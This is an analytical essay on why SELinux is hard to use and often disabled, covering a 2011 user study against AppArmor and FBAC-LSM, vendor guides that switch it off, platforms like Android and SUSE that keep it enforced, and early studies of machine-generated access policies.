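An experiment can hold the people, machines and problems constant to show how much of the trouble with SELinux comes from SELinux itself, which forum cases and surveys can't do. In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) had the same people confine the same two programs under SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM, the researchers' own system.

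The researchers recruited 46 people, mainly from information technology students at an Australian university, a Linux user group and an information security association. Of these, 39 finished the study. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who finished rated their computer skills at 5.8 on average and their knowledge of Linux at 3.5. A few managed Linux systems or provided security services for a living.

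The first program was the web browser Opera, which had to browse the web, download files and join online chats. The second was KSirtet, a game like Tetris. The participants knew it came from an unauthenticated website, but not that the researchers had turned it into a Trojan horse (malicious software that poses as something useful). While running, it tried 29 things the game did not need to do, such as reading `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds the hashed passwords of every account. The researchers had also loosened the Unix permissions on the test machines, so only the participant's policy could block the game's access to those files.

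Each participant used the three systems in random order, on virtual machines made to look alike. For each system, they watched one video about how it worked and another showing how to confine a text editor with it. They also received the second video's script on paper. They could ask the supervisor for help but couldn't search the internet. The researchers suggested spending no more than about an hour per system.

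### Three ways to write a policy

Under SELinux, participants first used a graphical tool to enter the program's location, its network ports and the files it managed. The tool produced a skeleton policy in permissive mode. Participants then ran the program, used command-line tools to turn the logged violations into rules, edited a text file to take the domain out of permissive mode, and compiled and loaded the policy. If the program still didn't work, they went back to the log.

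AppArmor's wizard also relied on observed behavior. It prompted the participant to run the program, recorded the program's actions, and then presented each one for her to allow or deny.

FBAC-LSM doesn't need to run the program. Its user picks "functionalities", which are ready-made bundles of permissions with names like "Web Browser" or "Game". The tool examines the program, suggests functionalities that seem to fit, and guesses where the program keeps its files. The user corrects the guesses and saves the policy, which takes effect unless she switches it off.

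### Results

Afterwards the researchers checked by hand whether the programs on each participant's machine still worked. They then replaced each program with a scoring program that attempted every sensitive access and recorded which attempts succeeded.

| Measure | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean usability score (0 to 100) | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Created an enforced policy for the browser | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
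| Left a browser policy unenforced | 3 of 31 | 10 of 38 | 0 of 39 |
| Browser ran under the enforced policy | 3 of 7 (43%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
| Created an enforced policy for the game | 2 of 9 (22%) | 27 of 38 (71%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Game ran under the enforced policy | 2 of 2 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 32 of 32 |
| Mean minutes spent on the system | 45 | 29 | 40 |

The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire with ten alternately favourable and unfavourable statements about a product. Standard scoring gives each answer 0 to 4 points, reversing the unfavourable statements, and multiplies the total by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage. Under the published guidelines that Schreuders and colleagues use, a score below 50 is unacceptable, one from 50 to 70 is marginal, and one above 70 is passable. SELinux scores far below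 70, and FBAC-LSM just above it. In an earlier study, ten users gave a score of 44.2 to Polaris, a Windows confinement tool designed to be usable.

The two browser percentages describe successive steps, and an administrator needs both to succeed. Multiplying them gives the share of people who ended up with a confined, working browser: 3 of 31 under SELinux (10%), 14 of 38 under AppArmor (37%) and 34 of 39 under FBAC-LSM (87%). The browser's required tasks included chat, which only one person's enforced SELinux policy allowed.

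The experiment shows that far fewer people finished an SELinux policy than an AppArmor one. According to the paper's statistical test, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The experiment doesn't show that a finished SELinux policy is more likely to break the browser, because the 43% for SELinux comes from seven people. One more success would have made it 57%, slightly above AppArmor's figure.

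AppArmor's short times are weaker evidence in its favor than they appear, because the researchers saw some participants click "Allow" on each rule as fast as they could. The difference between SELinux's 45 minutes and FBAC-LSM's 40 was not statistically significant, though participants felt that FBAC-LSM was the most efficient of the three.

### How the SELinux policies failed

Most people who failed under SELinux had no browser policy at all. This was true of 21 of the 31 whose machines the researchers could test. Several participants said they weren't comfortable with console commands and had used only the graphical tools, which left them with a skeleton policy that SELinux never applied to the browser.

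Three more had a policy that was still permissive. The graphical tool leaves every new policy in that mode so that its author can refine it, and some participants forgot the manual edit needed to enforce it. The problem was more common with AppArmor, because leaving its wizard early also left the policy unenforced. All the participants had watched a video explaining the difference between enforced and unenforced policies, but the researchers still think many didn't realise that their policies were having no effect. This is plausible, since a program runs normally under a permissive policy.

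The policy's `dontaudit` rules also caused trouble because they often hid some of the accesses Opera needed to start. The handout told participants to make SELinux log everything, which buried the useful entries among many unrelated messages.

Seven SELinux machines froze at start-up with a denial message on the screen, apparently because of rules that participants had written. The same number of participants managed to enforce a browser policy. The researchers couldn't test the frozen machines and left them out of the percentages, along with one that crashed for an unknown reason, so the 23% overstates how well participants did with SELinux.

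The game policies failed for another reason. Fedora's policy already contained rules for KSirtet, and they conflicted with any new policy for it. SELinux reported the conflict on the command line, but the message was so obscure that the researchers missed it during setup, as did the four people in the pilot study and most participants. The conflict stopped 22 people from confining the game before the researchers found it and removed the old rules for the last nine. The old rules gave no protection against any of the threats tested.

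That accident spoiled part of the experiment, but it is also a finding, because Schreuders and his co-authors had studied these systems for years and still did not notice that the task was impossible on the machine they had prepared.

### The game and the password file

Participants were much more successful at producing enforced policies with AppArmor than with SELinux, but many of their AppArmor policies for the game gave almost no protection. According to the paper, 74% of the participants who created an enforced AppArmor policy let the game read `/etc/shadow`.

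The paper's table doesn't support that wording. It shows that the game could read the file on 28 of all 38 AppArmor machines (74%), but on 11 of the 38 the game had no enforced policy. If the game could read the file on all 11, as it should have with the loosened Unix permissions, then 17 of the 27 enforced policies (63%) allowed it. FBAC-LSM's 6% does seem to count only enforced policies (2 of 32), so the like-for-like comparison is 63% against 6%, which is still a large gap. Under SELinux, the game could read the file on all nine machines without the rule conflict, including the two with an enforced policy.

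The cause is the learning step. AppArmor's wizard records what a program does and shows the user a list of its requests. A Trojan horse does malicious things during the recording, so its attempt to read the password file appears among requests for fonts and settings files, and the user has to spot it. The wizard rated the severity of some requests, but the ratings were often missing, and many participants found them ambiguous. The people who noticed nothing suspicious included doctoral candidates in computing, security professionals and Linux administrators. AppArmor's chief architect had missed Thunderbird's puzzling privilege in the demonstration in much the same way.

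This weakness is worse in SELinux's log-based rules because there was no graphical tool to step users through the generated rules one at a time. The researchers believe most participants loaded whatever rules the tools produced. The usual procedure also leaves a program unconfined while the tool records its behavior, so a malicious program can do damage before the policy exists. The researchers encouraged participants to develop the policy with enforcement on, but few did, and the more experienced participants they saw try it still failed to stop the game.

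Learning a policy from a program's behaviour worked reasonably well when the program was trustworthy. Among the 23 people who enforced a browser policy under both AppArmor and FBAC-LSM, the AppArmor policies left an average of 4.7 of 23 sensitive resources exposed, compared with 7.8 for the FBAC-LSM policies. But only 57% of those AppArmor policies let the browser work.

Across both programs, the researchers counted how many of 52 sensitive resources remained exposed. The averages were 43.0 for SELinux, 30.3 for AppArmor and 14.3 for FBAC-LSM. The paper seems to say that these averages come only from the people who took part after the rule conflict was removed, about nine, but the test statistic reported with them, 36.32, is impossible for fewer than 19 people. The order of the three systems is probably right, since the paper's fuller tables agree with it, but the exact averages may be wrong.

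### How much weight the experiment can bear

The researchers built FBAC-LSM, the system that won, and the study formed part of the doctoral thesis that proposed it, Schreuders's *Functionality-based application confinement*. They took the sensible precautions of not telling participants who had made FBAC-LSM, randomizing the order of the systems, and using a program to score security. They also reported results unfavorable to FBAC-LSM, such as AppArmor's tighter browser policies.

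The researchers still had the advantage of choosing the tasks. FBAC-LSM works well when somebody has already written a functionality for the kind of program being confined, and this was true of both programs. The researchers argue that the tasks were hard for their own tool because its suggestions weren't quite right for either program. For Opera it suggested "Web Browser", and users had to add "IRC Client" themselves to allow chat. Chat worked under only 19 of the 35 enforced policies. So people accepted FBAC-LSM's suggestions about as readily as they clicked "Allow" in AppArmor, and they did better mainly because the suggestions were better.

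FBAC-LSM also shifts the hard work onto whoever writes the functionalities. The one for web browsers mistakenly granted access to Firefox's files, so Opera could read Firefox's form history on 38 of the 39 machines. One correction would have fixed all of them. Fedora's central policy involves the same trade-off. Schreuders (2010) told AppArmor's developers in *FBAC-LSM as a front end for AppArmor* that his system's kernel component was functional "but needs a lot of work". He had written its policies for an old version of the KDE desktop and had largely not updated them. He proposed using its interface to generate AppArmor rules. A tool in that state can do best in an experiment with two programs, but a distribution has to supply policies for thousands.

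A more basic limit is that participants wrote new policies from scratch, which most administrators never do. Administrators who run Apache on Red Hat's distribution get a finished policy and only have to fix it when it blocks something, usually by changing a label or a boolean. The experiment didn't test either kind of fix. Its participants also knew less about Linux than most people who look after servers. The score of 34.6 is therefore weak evidence of how hard `restorecon` is to use, and it can't directly explain why administrators switch SELinux off.

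The study does bear on custom applications that run unconfined because nobody has written a policy for them. Its participants had to confine programs in the same way, and in 45 minutes spent on two programs they had about a one in ten chance of ending up with a browser that was confined and still worked. An experienced administrator should do better, though experience didn't help the professionals in the study catch the Trojan horse.

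The SELinux machines ran Fedora 11, released in 2009, and the graphical tools may have improved since then. But administrators still generate rules with `audit2allow`, so they still have to decide which logged accesses are legitimate, the step that caused the most serious failures.

### Follow-up studies

The participants also wrote comments. *Towards usable application-oriented access controls* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2012) sorts them into themes to explain why the three systems fared so differently, and proposes changes to each system. According to a later summary, the themes include policy complexity, and the proposals include better documentation and closer integration with the operating system. The comments help explain the measured results, but they come from the same people in the same sessions, so they aren't independent evidence that SELinux is harder to use.

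A separate group reached a similar result soon afterwards. In *An empirical study of three access control systems*, Hu, Mayo and Wallace (2013) observed people using ordinary Unix permissions, SELinux and a "file system firewall", which controls access with rules like those of a network firewall and can consider circumstances such as the time of day. Beginners found the firewall easier to use and faster to learn than the other two. As in the earlier study, the researchers had designed the system that outperformed SELinux. SELinux may be easy to improve on, or the researchers may have designed tests that favoured their own systems. Both are probably true, and only a study by someone with no system to promote would show how much each contributed.

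A third group tried to help people understand an existing SELinux policy. *Visualization-based policy analysis for SELinux* (Xu, Shehab and Ahn, 2012) presented a tool that draws the policy as a picture in which administrators can look for rules that break their security goals, and tested it on users. Finding a bad rule in a finished policy is a different skill from writing a policy, and is probably easier to support with pictures.

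Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of SELinux with AppArmor. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) found very little earlier research on how people use sandboxing tools, which limit what a program can do, and named the work by Schreuders and his colleagues as the closest to their own.

Their experiment concerned seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which system calls (requests to the kernel) a program may make. Unlike SELinux's policy, a seccomp filter is part of the program, so the program's developers normally write it. The researchers paid seven developers who had used seccomp before about $250 each and gave them an hour to sandbox a 115-line program that checks whether a server is reachable and writes the answer to a log. Six succeeded. They all wanted to permit only what the program needed, but the number of system calls they permitted ranged from 9 to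 27.

The two longest lists came from developers who had run the program under `strace`, a tool that records system calls, and permitted everything it recorded. That included 15 calls the program didn't need, some of which it used only during startup. One of the 15 was `execv`, which would let an intruder launch other programs. Building a policy from recorded behaviour had again granted too much, this time with a benign program and an experienced user.

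One of those two had pasted the `strace` output into ChatGPT and asked it to write the filter. The first version allowed everything by default, which he quickly noticed. The next version stopped the program after a few rounds. The program renames its log file when the file gets big, and that hadn't happened while `strace` was recording. He found the cause after a hint from the researchers. He had expected ChatGPT to make the work much faster, but he took the longest of the six. One participant is too few to judge language models by, and the study appeared in 2025, so newer models may well do better. But a better model would miss the renaming too if it had only the same recording and not the program's code.

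Several of these developers also deliberately left their filters loose. One, P3, could have restricted the kind of network connection the program made, but said the filter would then break if a server moved to a newer type of address. The researchers say that seven people are too few to generalise from. Still, P3's reasoning applies to any policy that somebody has to maintain, because a narrow rule is more likely to need changing when the software does.

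### Policies written by machines

If writing SELinux rules is too hard for most people, software might write them instead. *CASPR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends SELinux rules without using a language model. It compares types by the rules that mention them, where their files are stored, the log entries they appear in and the groups the policy puts them in. It then clusters similar types and recommends that a new type get the permissions that are usual in its cluster. This fills a gap, because most earlier methods had no information to use when a type had no rules yet.

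The average accuracy was 91.6%. The F1 score, which falls both when a method recommends wrong rules and when it misses right ones, was 93.8%. These are good results for a statistical method, but roughly one decision in twelve is wrong, and an administrator who can't write the rules may not be able to tell which one. The method also relies on similar things deserving similar access, which fails for the moved web page because SELinux can't distinguish it from a private letter.

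As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have had a language model write SELinux policy and measured what the policy permits. *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) trains other kinds of machine-learning models to detect violations in SELinux policies, and mentions language models only as a future way to explain violations in plain words. *Using Alloy to verify SELinux policies*, a post on a formal verification tool's user forum, proposes generating policy with a language model and checking it with formal methods, but reports no results.

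The closest evidence concerns other policy languages. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well a language model turns written access policies into Rego, a language that companies use to control access to applications and cloud services. In a single attempt, the model got wrong 62.5% of the policies that should deny something. Often it wrote code that denied access by default but left out the rule that explicitly forbids the action. It also dropped conditions. When the written policy limited access to a record's owner, 60% of the model's versions omitted that limit, so unauthorized people could reach the record. Code with these errors can still compile.

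The paper's own method works in several steps, and the single attempt is the baseline it is meant to beat, so the baseline may understate what language models can do. Forgotten prohibitions would also matter less in SELinux, because it denies by default and leaving one out usually changes nothing. Dropped conditions would matter more, because SELinux's ordinary rules can't express a condition like "only the owner's own files". The policy writer has to create a narrow type instead, and a model that skips this step may write the same broad rule for `user_home_t` that `audit2allow` would.

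*Reparo* (October 2026) also let models repair the policies they wrote. It had models write access policies for 228 software projects in Rego and two similar languages, Cedar and OpenFGA, and measured the share that each language's own checker accepted before and after repair. Repair helped, but how much depended on the model and the language. After repair, one small open model, Gemma-4-12B, reached 92.2% in Cedar but only 39.7% in OpenFGA. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still had eight invalid Cedar statements, all from one project. The checker had flagged them, but its error messages didn't indicate the right correction, which is also a common complaint about SELinux denial records.

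Passing a checker and getting the blocked program to run are both weak tests of a policy. A useful trial of language models on SELinux would have to count what each policy still lets the program do, as the scoring program did in 2011, and include at least one program that misbehaves while the model is observing it.

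## Who writes the policy: vendors that say switch it off, platforms that keep it on

An administrator who meets a denial can fix it or turn enforcement off. But software vendors often tell customers in their installation guides to disable SELinux or make it permissive before they start. In 2007, some of Linux's leading developers argued about why vendors do this and whether anyone could make them stop.

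### Cheaper to switch it off

The argument began over Smack, a simpler label-based mandatory access control system that Casey Schaufler had offered for inclusion in the kernel. At the time, SELinux was the only security system in the kernel that used Linux Security Modules (LSM), a general interface that other systems could also use. In the October 2007 thread *Smack: Simplified Mandatory Access Control Kernel*, Morris praised Smack's code but objected that merging it would permanently commit Linux to LSM. He argued that application developers who saw several security schemes would either run into trouble trying to support them all or, more likely, ignore them. He wanted Linux to have a single architecture, SELinux, which was flexible enough to express many security models. Smalley agreed, and predicted that merging many dissimilar modules would create chaos for developers and users.

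Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final word on its kernel, refused to remove the interface. He said he was happy to pick one process scheduler for everybody because people can measure a scheduler's performance. Security experts had no such measurements and still disagreed among themselves.

Ted Ts'o, a kernel developer who worked on file systems, argued that people need different security systems, just as they need different file systems, because they face different threats and will put up with different amounts of inconvenience. The NSA has to approve any system that handles classified data for the US government, so it can force programmers and users to accept the inconvenience. Commercial customers have no such "big stick". Products like Oracle's database and IBM's WebSphere run on several operating systems, and Ts'o thought their makers would never write a complicated policy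 for just one operating system when it was "much simpler and cheaper to tell users to disable SELinux". He said some vendors already did this when customers complained that an application costing ten times as much as their Linux distribution wouldn't run.

He argues that a vendor that writes a policy takes on the work of writing it and revising it with every release. If the customer disables SELinux instead, the customer bears the extra risk, and the vendor may never hear about a break-in that a policy would have contained. A customer who has spent far more on the application than on the operating system is also likely to put the application first.

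Ts'o's warning that developers would refuse to rewrite their programs for a Linux-specific interface doesn't fit SELinux. It checks ordinary system calls, so most programs need only a policy or an unconfined domain, not rewriting. His evidence was also thin. He had once enabled SELinux, watched all his applications fail, and sworn off it, and he didn't name the vendors he had in mind. In an earlier message from December 2006, he wrote that he had never tried SELinux and, in the next sentence, that he had tried enabling it and seen things "break spectacularly". He presumably meant that he had never used it for long.

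Ts'o and Morris both expected application developers to ignore SELinux. Morris blamed the number of competing schemes, and Ts'o blamed the work of supporting even one. A vendor that supports only Red Hat's distribution has only SELinux to deal with, so that distribution is a fair test of the two explanations. Many of the instructions to turn SELinux off apply to Red Hat's distribution or its rebuilds, which favours Ts'o's explanation.

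Torvalds wrote the next day that the problem with SELinux was the practice and not the theory, because "it's too hard to use". He had also written that SELinux was so irrelevant to his own usage that he didn't run it, a remark that Alan Cox, another kernel developer, quoted in reply. By 2009 Torvalds was calling it a complex disaster, and said he turned it off and knew many other sane people who did. In the same message he argued that security is not just for people who care deeply about it, since careful people depend on everyone else's machines being secure too. He concluded that the kernel's other protections had to work without SELinux. His argument is also a reason to want a protection that ordinary users will leave on.

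### The SELinux developers' answers

The thread's index lists no direct reply to Ts'o, but SELinux's developers addressed the same questions elsewhere. In *Request to re-add option to disable SELinux*, Morris (2008) replied to people on Fedora's development list who wanted the option restored to the installer. Cox had doubted that many users knew enough to weigh the risk. Morris agreed, and called leaving the decision to them "possibly the worst option". He thought the operating system's developers had to get security right and make it usable, which was difficult but not impossible. He wanted MAC to be a standard part of every system, because separate "secure" editions of Unix had repeatedly failed.

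Under this plan, the distribution writes the policy, so vendors don't have to. Morris didn't explain how a distribution could write one for commercial software that it neither ships nor has the source code for. The targeted policy avoids the problem by leaving such software unconfined, and therefore unprotected.

The developers conceded much of Torvalds's complaint. Edge (2008), in *OLS*, reports a talk in which Morris described usability as a "fundamental problem in security" and SELinux's documentation as "in some ways really bad". He said developers had improved SELinux since 2005 by splitting the policy into modules, reorganising its code and building setroubleshoot. He also partly blamed the applications, saying that Red Hat's developers found bugs in them every time they switched SELinux on. Morris (2007), in *Linus*, accepted some responsibility for the belief that SELinux is one fixed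 access model, because its developers had explained that it was a general architecture but had not demonstrated it.

None of this gave a software company a reason to write a policy or to test its product with SELinux on. *Software not working?* (Joshua, 2006), a blog post by a developer of SELinux's policy tools, had proposed one the year before the argument. Joshua wanted customers to tell vendors they would not disable SELinux, and expected vendors to fix their software once refusing cost them sales. Each customer would then have, on a smaller scale, the role the NSA had in Ts'o's argument. But a customer who has already bought the product and needs it working has far less power than an agency that can block a sale, and Joshua reported no company that had given in.

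### When SELinux gets the blame

Joshua wrote the post after a company's cofounder told him to disable SELinux to fix a program he was trying out. His machine was already in permissive mode, so SELinux wasn't blocking anything, and the program ran in the unconfined domain anyway.

The program had two faults. Joshua found the first by reading source code that the company sent him, and wrote a small test that reproduced it with or without SELinux. In the second, which was harder to find, the program passed garbage to the kernel in place of a file name. The cause was memory corruption connected with the way Joshua had built his own program. The company had suspected that SELinux was garbling the request. SELinux can refuse a request but doesn't alter it.

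A customer who had followed the advice would have lost SELinux's protection and still had a broken program. The company's mistake is understandable, because an obscure failure on a machine with SELinux enabled looks much the same whether or not SELinux caused it, and the support staff can't see the customer's log. Asking the customer to turn SELinux off takes one email and rules out one possible cause, but SELinux then stays off unless someone tells the customer to turn it back on.

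Joshua searched the web for "disable selinux" and found similar advice from VMware, Novell, Oracle, Sun, the printer maker Brother and several open-source projects. He blamed ignorance and the reputation SELinux had acquired with Fedora Core 2.

### What vendors ask for now

Instructions to disable SELinux are still common in documentation. Two examples are from control panels for managing websites, mail and databases on a server. One is cPanel's *Installation Guide*, and the other is CyberPanel's *Installer script disables SELinux*, a thread in which the company defends its installer. Oracle's *Disabling SELinux* is for its monitoring product, Session Monitor, and Huawei's Kunpeng page of the same name is for servers with Huawei's own processors. Cloudera's *Disabling SELinux*, for a platform that processes large datasets across many machines, has a milder successor, *Setting SELinux Mode*.

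| Product | What the vendor requires | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| cPanel | Disabled | Enforcing mode stops it from working, and permissive mode fills the log |
| CyberPanel | Disabled by its installer | Other panels do the same, SELinux causes conflicts, and support is harder |
| Oracle Session Monitor | Disabled | None |
| Cloudera, older guide | "Disable", though the steps set permissive mode | None |
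| Cloudera, later guide | Permissive, if deployment gives trouble | Trouble with deployment |
| Kunpeng servers | Disabled on every machine | SELinux may restrict what applications can access |
| Chef 360 | Enabled but permissive on worker machines | None, though Chef labels the setting experimental |

Hosting panels have the most understandable difficulty with SELinux. A panel rearranges the files and settings of the web, mail and database servers, which the targeted policy confines. Every unusual file location needs a label, and every new connection between services may need a rule. The panel's developers could supply both, but they would have to update them as the distribution's policy changes.

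CyberPanel's first reason, that most hosting panels either disable SELinux or require customers to, is weaker. The company cited cPanel as an example. If each vendor treats the others' instructions as a reason for its own, the practice can outlast whatever conflicts started it. A hosting company that wants to keep SELinux on then has few panels to choose from.

cPanel's objection to permissive mode, that it generates too many log entries, may help explain why disabled hosts outnumbered permissive ones in the Smolt data. cPanel also says that Rocky Linux disables SELinux by default. Rocky is a rebuild of Red Hat's distribution, which enables it, so the statement may describe only the system images that cPanel's owner supplies. On AlmaLinux, cPanel requires customers to disable SELinux if they got the operating system from anywhere else. Customers who use the supplied images may never make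 the decision at all.

cPanel recommends turning off the system's firewall as well as SELinux before installation, and Cloudera's next step after disabling SELinux is to disable the firewall. Either protection can stop an installation for reasons that the installer can't easily report. But cPanel tells customers to set up another firewall afterwards, while it requires SELinux to stay off for as long as they use the product.

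Vendors seem to give some of these instructions out of habit. Huawei tells customers to disable SELinux on all machines, though it warns that this may make them more vulnerable. Kunpeng's *Configuring SELinux*, a guide to cluster storage on the same processors, calls only for permissive mode. Cloudera first required every customer to change the setting but later suggested doing so only if deployment failed. If Cloudera's newer guide is right, many customers who followed the older one gave up enforcement unnecessarily.

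Other projects have updated their instructions for disabling SELinux as the kernel changed. Chubinidze, in *[doc] Add step for SELinux disabling on deployment host*, added a step to the guide for OpenStack-Ansible, which installs private clouds. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and later, the step uses the startup option `selinux=0`, the remaining way to disable SELinux after kernel developers removed the run-time switch.

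No published study seems to have counted such lines across installation guides or configuration scripts. These examples show that the practice continues, but vendors whose software works under enforcement have little reason to mention SELinux, so a search for instructions mostly finds vendors whose software has trouble with it.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs containers (programs packaged with their files and isolated from one another) across many machines, shows how such an instruction can spread. In January, coeki (2017) reported that kubeadm, the project's installation tool, worked on Fedora in permissive mode but stopped in enforcing mode at the message "waiting for the control plane to become ready", which did not mention SELinux. He suspected a conflict over the label of etcd, the database where Kubernetes keeps its settings.

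A year later, Michael S. (2018) posted a denial record in *Kubeadm fail on Fedora Atomic Host with selinux set to enforced*. SELinux had stopped a Kubernetes component in the `container_t` domain from opening `sa.key`, a file with the type `cert_t`, which is for keys and certificates. Keeping containers away from key files is a sensible rule, but this component needed that file to do its job. Michael S. called `setenforce 0` "a solution, but not satisfying" and wrote a patch that moved only this component to `spc_t`, a domain for highly privileged containers, and left every other container confined.

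The installation guide used the broader repair, a command that put the whole machine in permissive mode. The setting lasted only until the next restart, when enforcement came back and broke the cluster. Georgiev fixed this in *install-kubeadm* by adding a line that makes the setting permanent, under a comment that describes it as "effectively disabling" SELinux.

Oracle went further in a release of its own Kubernetes product that it no longer fully supports. The installer checked every machine and exited with an error if it found SELinux enforcing. Oracle's reason was that containers needed access to the host's file system for the network between them to work. Only particular network components need that access, but the installer's requirement suspended the policy for every program on the machine.

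Kubernetes can run with SELinux on. The instructions for doing this in k0s, a packaged version of Kubernetes, require a ready-made container policy, correct labels on the installation files and SELinux support in the software that starts containers. Chef 360 runs on k0s, and its guide says that SELinux prevents faulty or compromised programs from causing harm, but requires permissive mode, in which SELinux blocks nothing. A vendor whose product is built on several others can enforce SELinux only if all of them work under enforcement.

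Talos Linux, an operating system made only to run Kubernetes, has the same problem. Its maker, Sidero Labs, wrote a policy to protect the system from the programs that run on it. Version 1.10 enabled SELinux, but in permissive mode by default, because some network and storage plugins don't work with the policy. Sidero Labs had tested enforcement only with the network plugin it supplies.

Labels also take time to apply. According to Kubernetes' *SELinux Volume Label Changes goes GA (and likely implications in v1.37)* (2026), the software that starts containers has historically changed the label on every file those containers can see, which can be slow when there are many files, especially on remote storage. In 2010, the kernel developer Ingo Molnar complained of waiting an hour or two for a large file system to relabel. He thought such waits hurt security more than anything else because they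 led people to turn SELinux off, and he preferred weaker protection that people would leave on.

Kubernetes' newer method puts one label on a whole storage volume when attaching it, so the number of files no longer matters. But it prevents two groups of containers with different labels from sharing a volume by using separate subfolders, which the old method allowed.

### Android

Google did the work that Ts'o thought application developers would refuse to do. Android 4.3, released in 2013, included SELinux in permissive mode. Version 4.4 enforced the policy on a few critical system services, and version 5.0, released in 2014, enforced it on every program. Retail phones have no setting that turns SELinux off. Owners can unlock some phones and install modified software, but an app's developer can't realistically ask for that in an installation guide.

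App developers also don't write policy. Android places ordinary apps in domains that Google has defined, and apps reach the camera or the network through Android's services. Developers have to work within those limits because customers can't lift them. Ts'o predicted that commercial developers would abandon an operating system that made Linux-specific demands on them. Android's enormous number of users gave developers a reason to stay, and its demands were part of an interface they had to learn anyway.

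Phone manufacturers do have to write policy for the services that run their own hardware. Google's requirements for Android-compatible devices forbid permissive domains, and its Compatibility Test Suite checks that devices comply. Google also supplies `neverallow` rules, which name accesses that no policy may grant. The tool that builds the policy stops with an error if another rule grants one. The test suite also checks the finished device against Google's list, so a manufacturer can't avoid a rule by deleting it. Manufacturers must pass these tests to ship Google's apps. This is the "big stick" that Ts'o said the commercial world lacked, though Google holds it as a platform owner rather than a buyer.

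The tests don't guarantee that a manufacturer's policy is good. In *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015), Elena Reshetova and colleagues analysed policies from several Android 5.0 phones and found that manufacturers overused catch-all default types and Google's ready-made domains. Some policies also had rules that seemed useless or dangerous.

Allowing a service to use a default type causes the same problem as the `var_t` rule that `audit2allow` wrote for `certwatch`, because the service also gains access to everything else that nobody has labelled. A `neverallow` rule prevents this only where Google foresaw the combination. An engineer with a phone to ship has the same motive as an administrator to write a broad rule, because it makes the hardware work and the test pass.

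Google was also still replacing the unconfined rules from 2013 when Android 5.0 began enforcing its policy on every program. Im and colleagues studied Google's policy without the manufacturers' additions, so their counts don't show how much the policy on a typical retail phone permitted.

### Distributions that enforce by default

Fedora and Red Hat can't require anything of the companies whose software their users install. They keep SELinux on by default and leave most outside software unconfined. Joshua pointed out in 2006 that, as a result, SELinux doesn't affect most users most of the time. Fedora Core 5 made one exception by blocking even unconfined programs from certain risky uses of memory, such as running code from the stack or loading libraries that have to modify their own code. Some commercial software did these things, and Joshua accused vendors of putting customers at risk to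 avoid five minutes of research. Finding the right label or boolean can be done in five minutes, but rebuilding a library would probably take longer.

The same restriction caused trouble at SUSE's community distribution, openSUSE, almost 20 years later. Its Tumbleweed edition had used AppArmor, but in February 2025 it made SELinux the default for new installations. Machines already running AppArmor kept it, so their owners avoided a relabel and new denials. Some programs broke under SELinux, including Windows games that run on Linux through translation software such as Wine. openSUSE offered players a boolean, `selinuxuser_execmod`, and an optional package that turns it on. Turning it on leaves SELinux enforcing but lifts the restriction for all unconfined programs, not just the game.

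SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16, the company's commercial distribution, also adopted SELinux in 2025. SUSE's *Understanding SELinux Basics* (2026) lists enforcing mode and the targeted policy as the defaults. The guide says SELinux has two modes, enforcing and permissive, and advises administrators to use permissive mode when SELinux causes problems. Its sample denial has the same cause as the denial for the site in `/srv/myweb/`.

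SUSE also offers a useful rule for interpreting denials. Denials that appear when an administrator sets up or upgrades a program are usually easy to fix, while a denial from a program that has been running for some time may be a blocked intrusion. The rule only helps if the administrator fixes the early denials, because leaving them in the log makes the later one hard to spot.

SUSE made a large exception for the business software SAP. A package that SUSE says is installed by default adjusts the policy so that SAP's applications can run unconfined, and it also puts SELinux in permissive mode. SUSE writes that the package "still" does this, which suggests that it expects to stop. Until then, SELinux logs policy violations on a server that may hold a company's accounts and payroll, but doesn't block them. Ts'o had said that the makers of expensive business applications would never write a policy,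 and SUSE has turned off enforcement itself to accommodate SAP.

Keeping SELinux on still means extra work for sites that combine software from several sources. In *Various Selinux errors in journalctld on RHEL 10.1*, a site running Open OnDemand, a web portal for research computing clusters, reported denials on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1. The portal already had a policy with its own domain, `ood_pun_t`, but SELinux blocked a command from Slurm, the cluster's job scheduler, from reading Slurm's settings in a folder under `/var/spool`. A policy for the portal therefore also has to account for where Slurm keeps its files. Setroubleshoot suggested generating a rule with `audit2allow`, but that rule would probably apply to the general type `var_spool_t` and so allow access to much more than Slurm's settings.

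### What kept enforcement on

Android, Red Hat, Fedora and SUSE each have a central team that writes the policy and maintains or selects most of the software it confines. When a program changes, that team can usually change the rule, the label or the program. Outside developers don't have to write policy for their programs to run. Their programs get a predefined domain, which is restrictive on Android and usually unconfined on the Linux distributions.

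Those two domains differ because of who controls the programming interface. Google could put third-party apps in a tight domain because it also decided how apps obtain files, contacts and network connections. Linux distributions run programs that expect to read whatever Unix permissions allow, and a tight domain would break them. Fedora learned this from its strict policy in 2004 and has not confined that kind of software since.

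Each platform kept SELinux on by covering less or permitting more. Fedora and Red Hat gave up confining users' own programs by default, and SUSE gave up enforcement for SAP. Google at first accepted very loose rules, and later accepted manufacturers' policies that passed its tests but granted too much. Sidero Labs wouldn't drop the incompatible plugins, so it doesn't enforce by default. These exemptions are more careful than an installation guide's instruction to disable SELinux, because the people who made them knew the policy and could narrow them later. Even so, SELinux gives little protection to some of the most valuable programs and data.

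A centrally written policy hasn't been enough to change what vendors do. Red Hat has supplied and maintained one for two decades, but it has no equivalent of Android's compatibility tests for everything customers install. cPanel can therefore sell software for rebuilds of Red Hat's distribution and require customers to turn SELinux off.

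## How machine-learning research engineers work, and how AI developers restrict them

Enforcement has lasted where the team that writes the policy also maintains or selects most of the software the policy confines. In machine-learning research, the users write much of the software. A research engineer at an AI developer changes a training script, runs it on a few processors, looks at the result and changes it again, perhaps every hour. A policy team can't list the files a program will need before its author has finished writing it.

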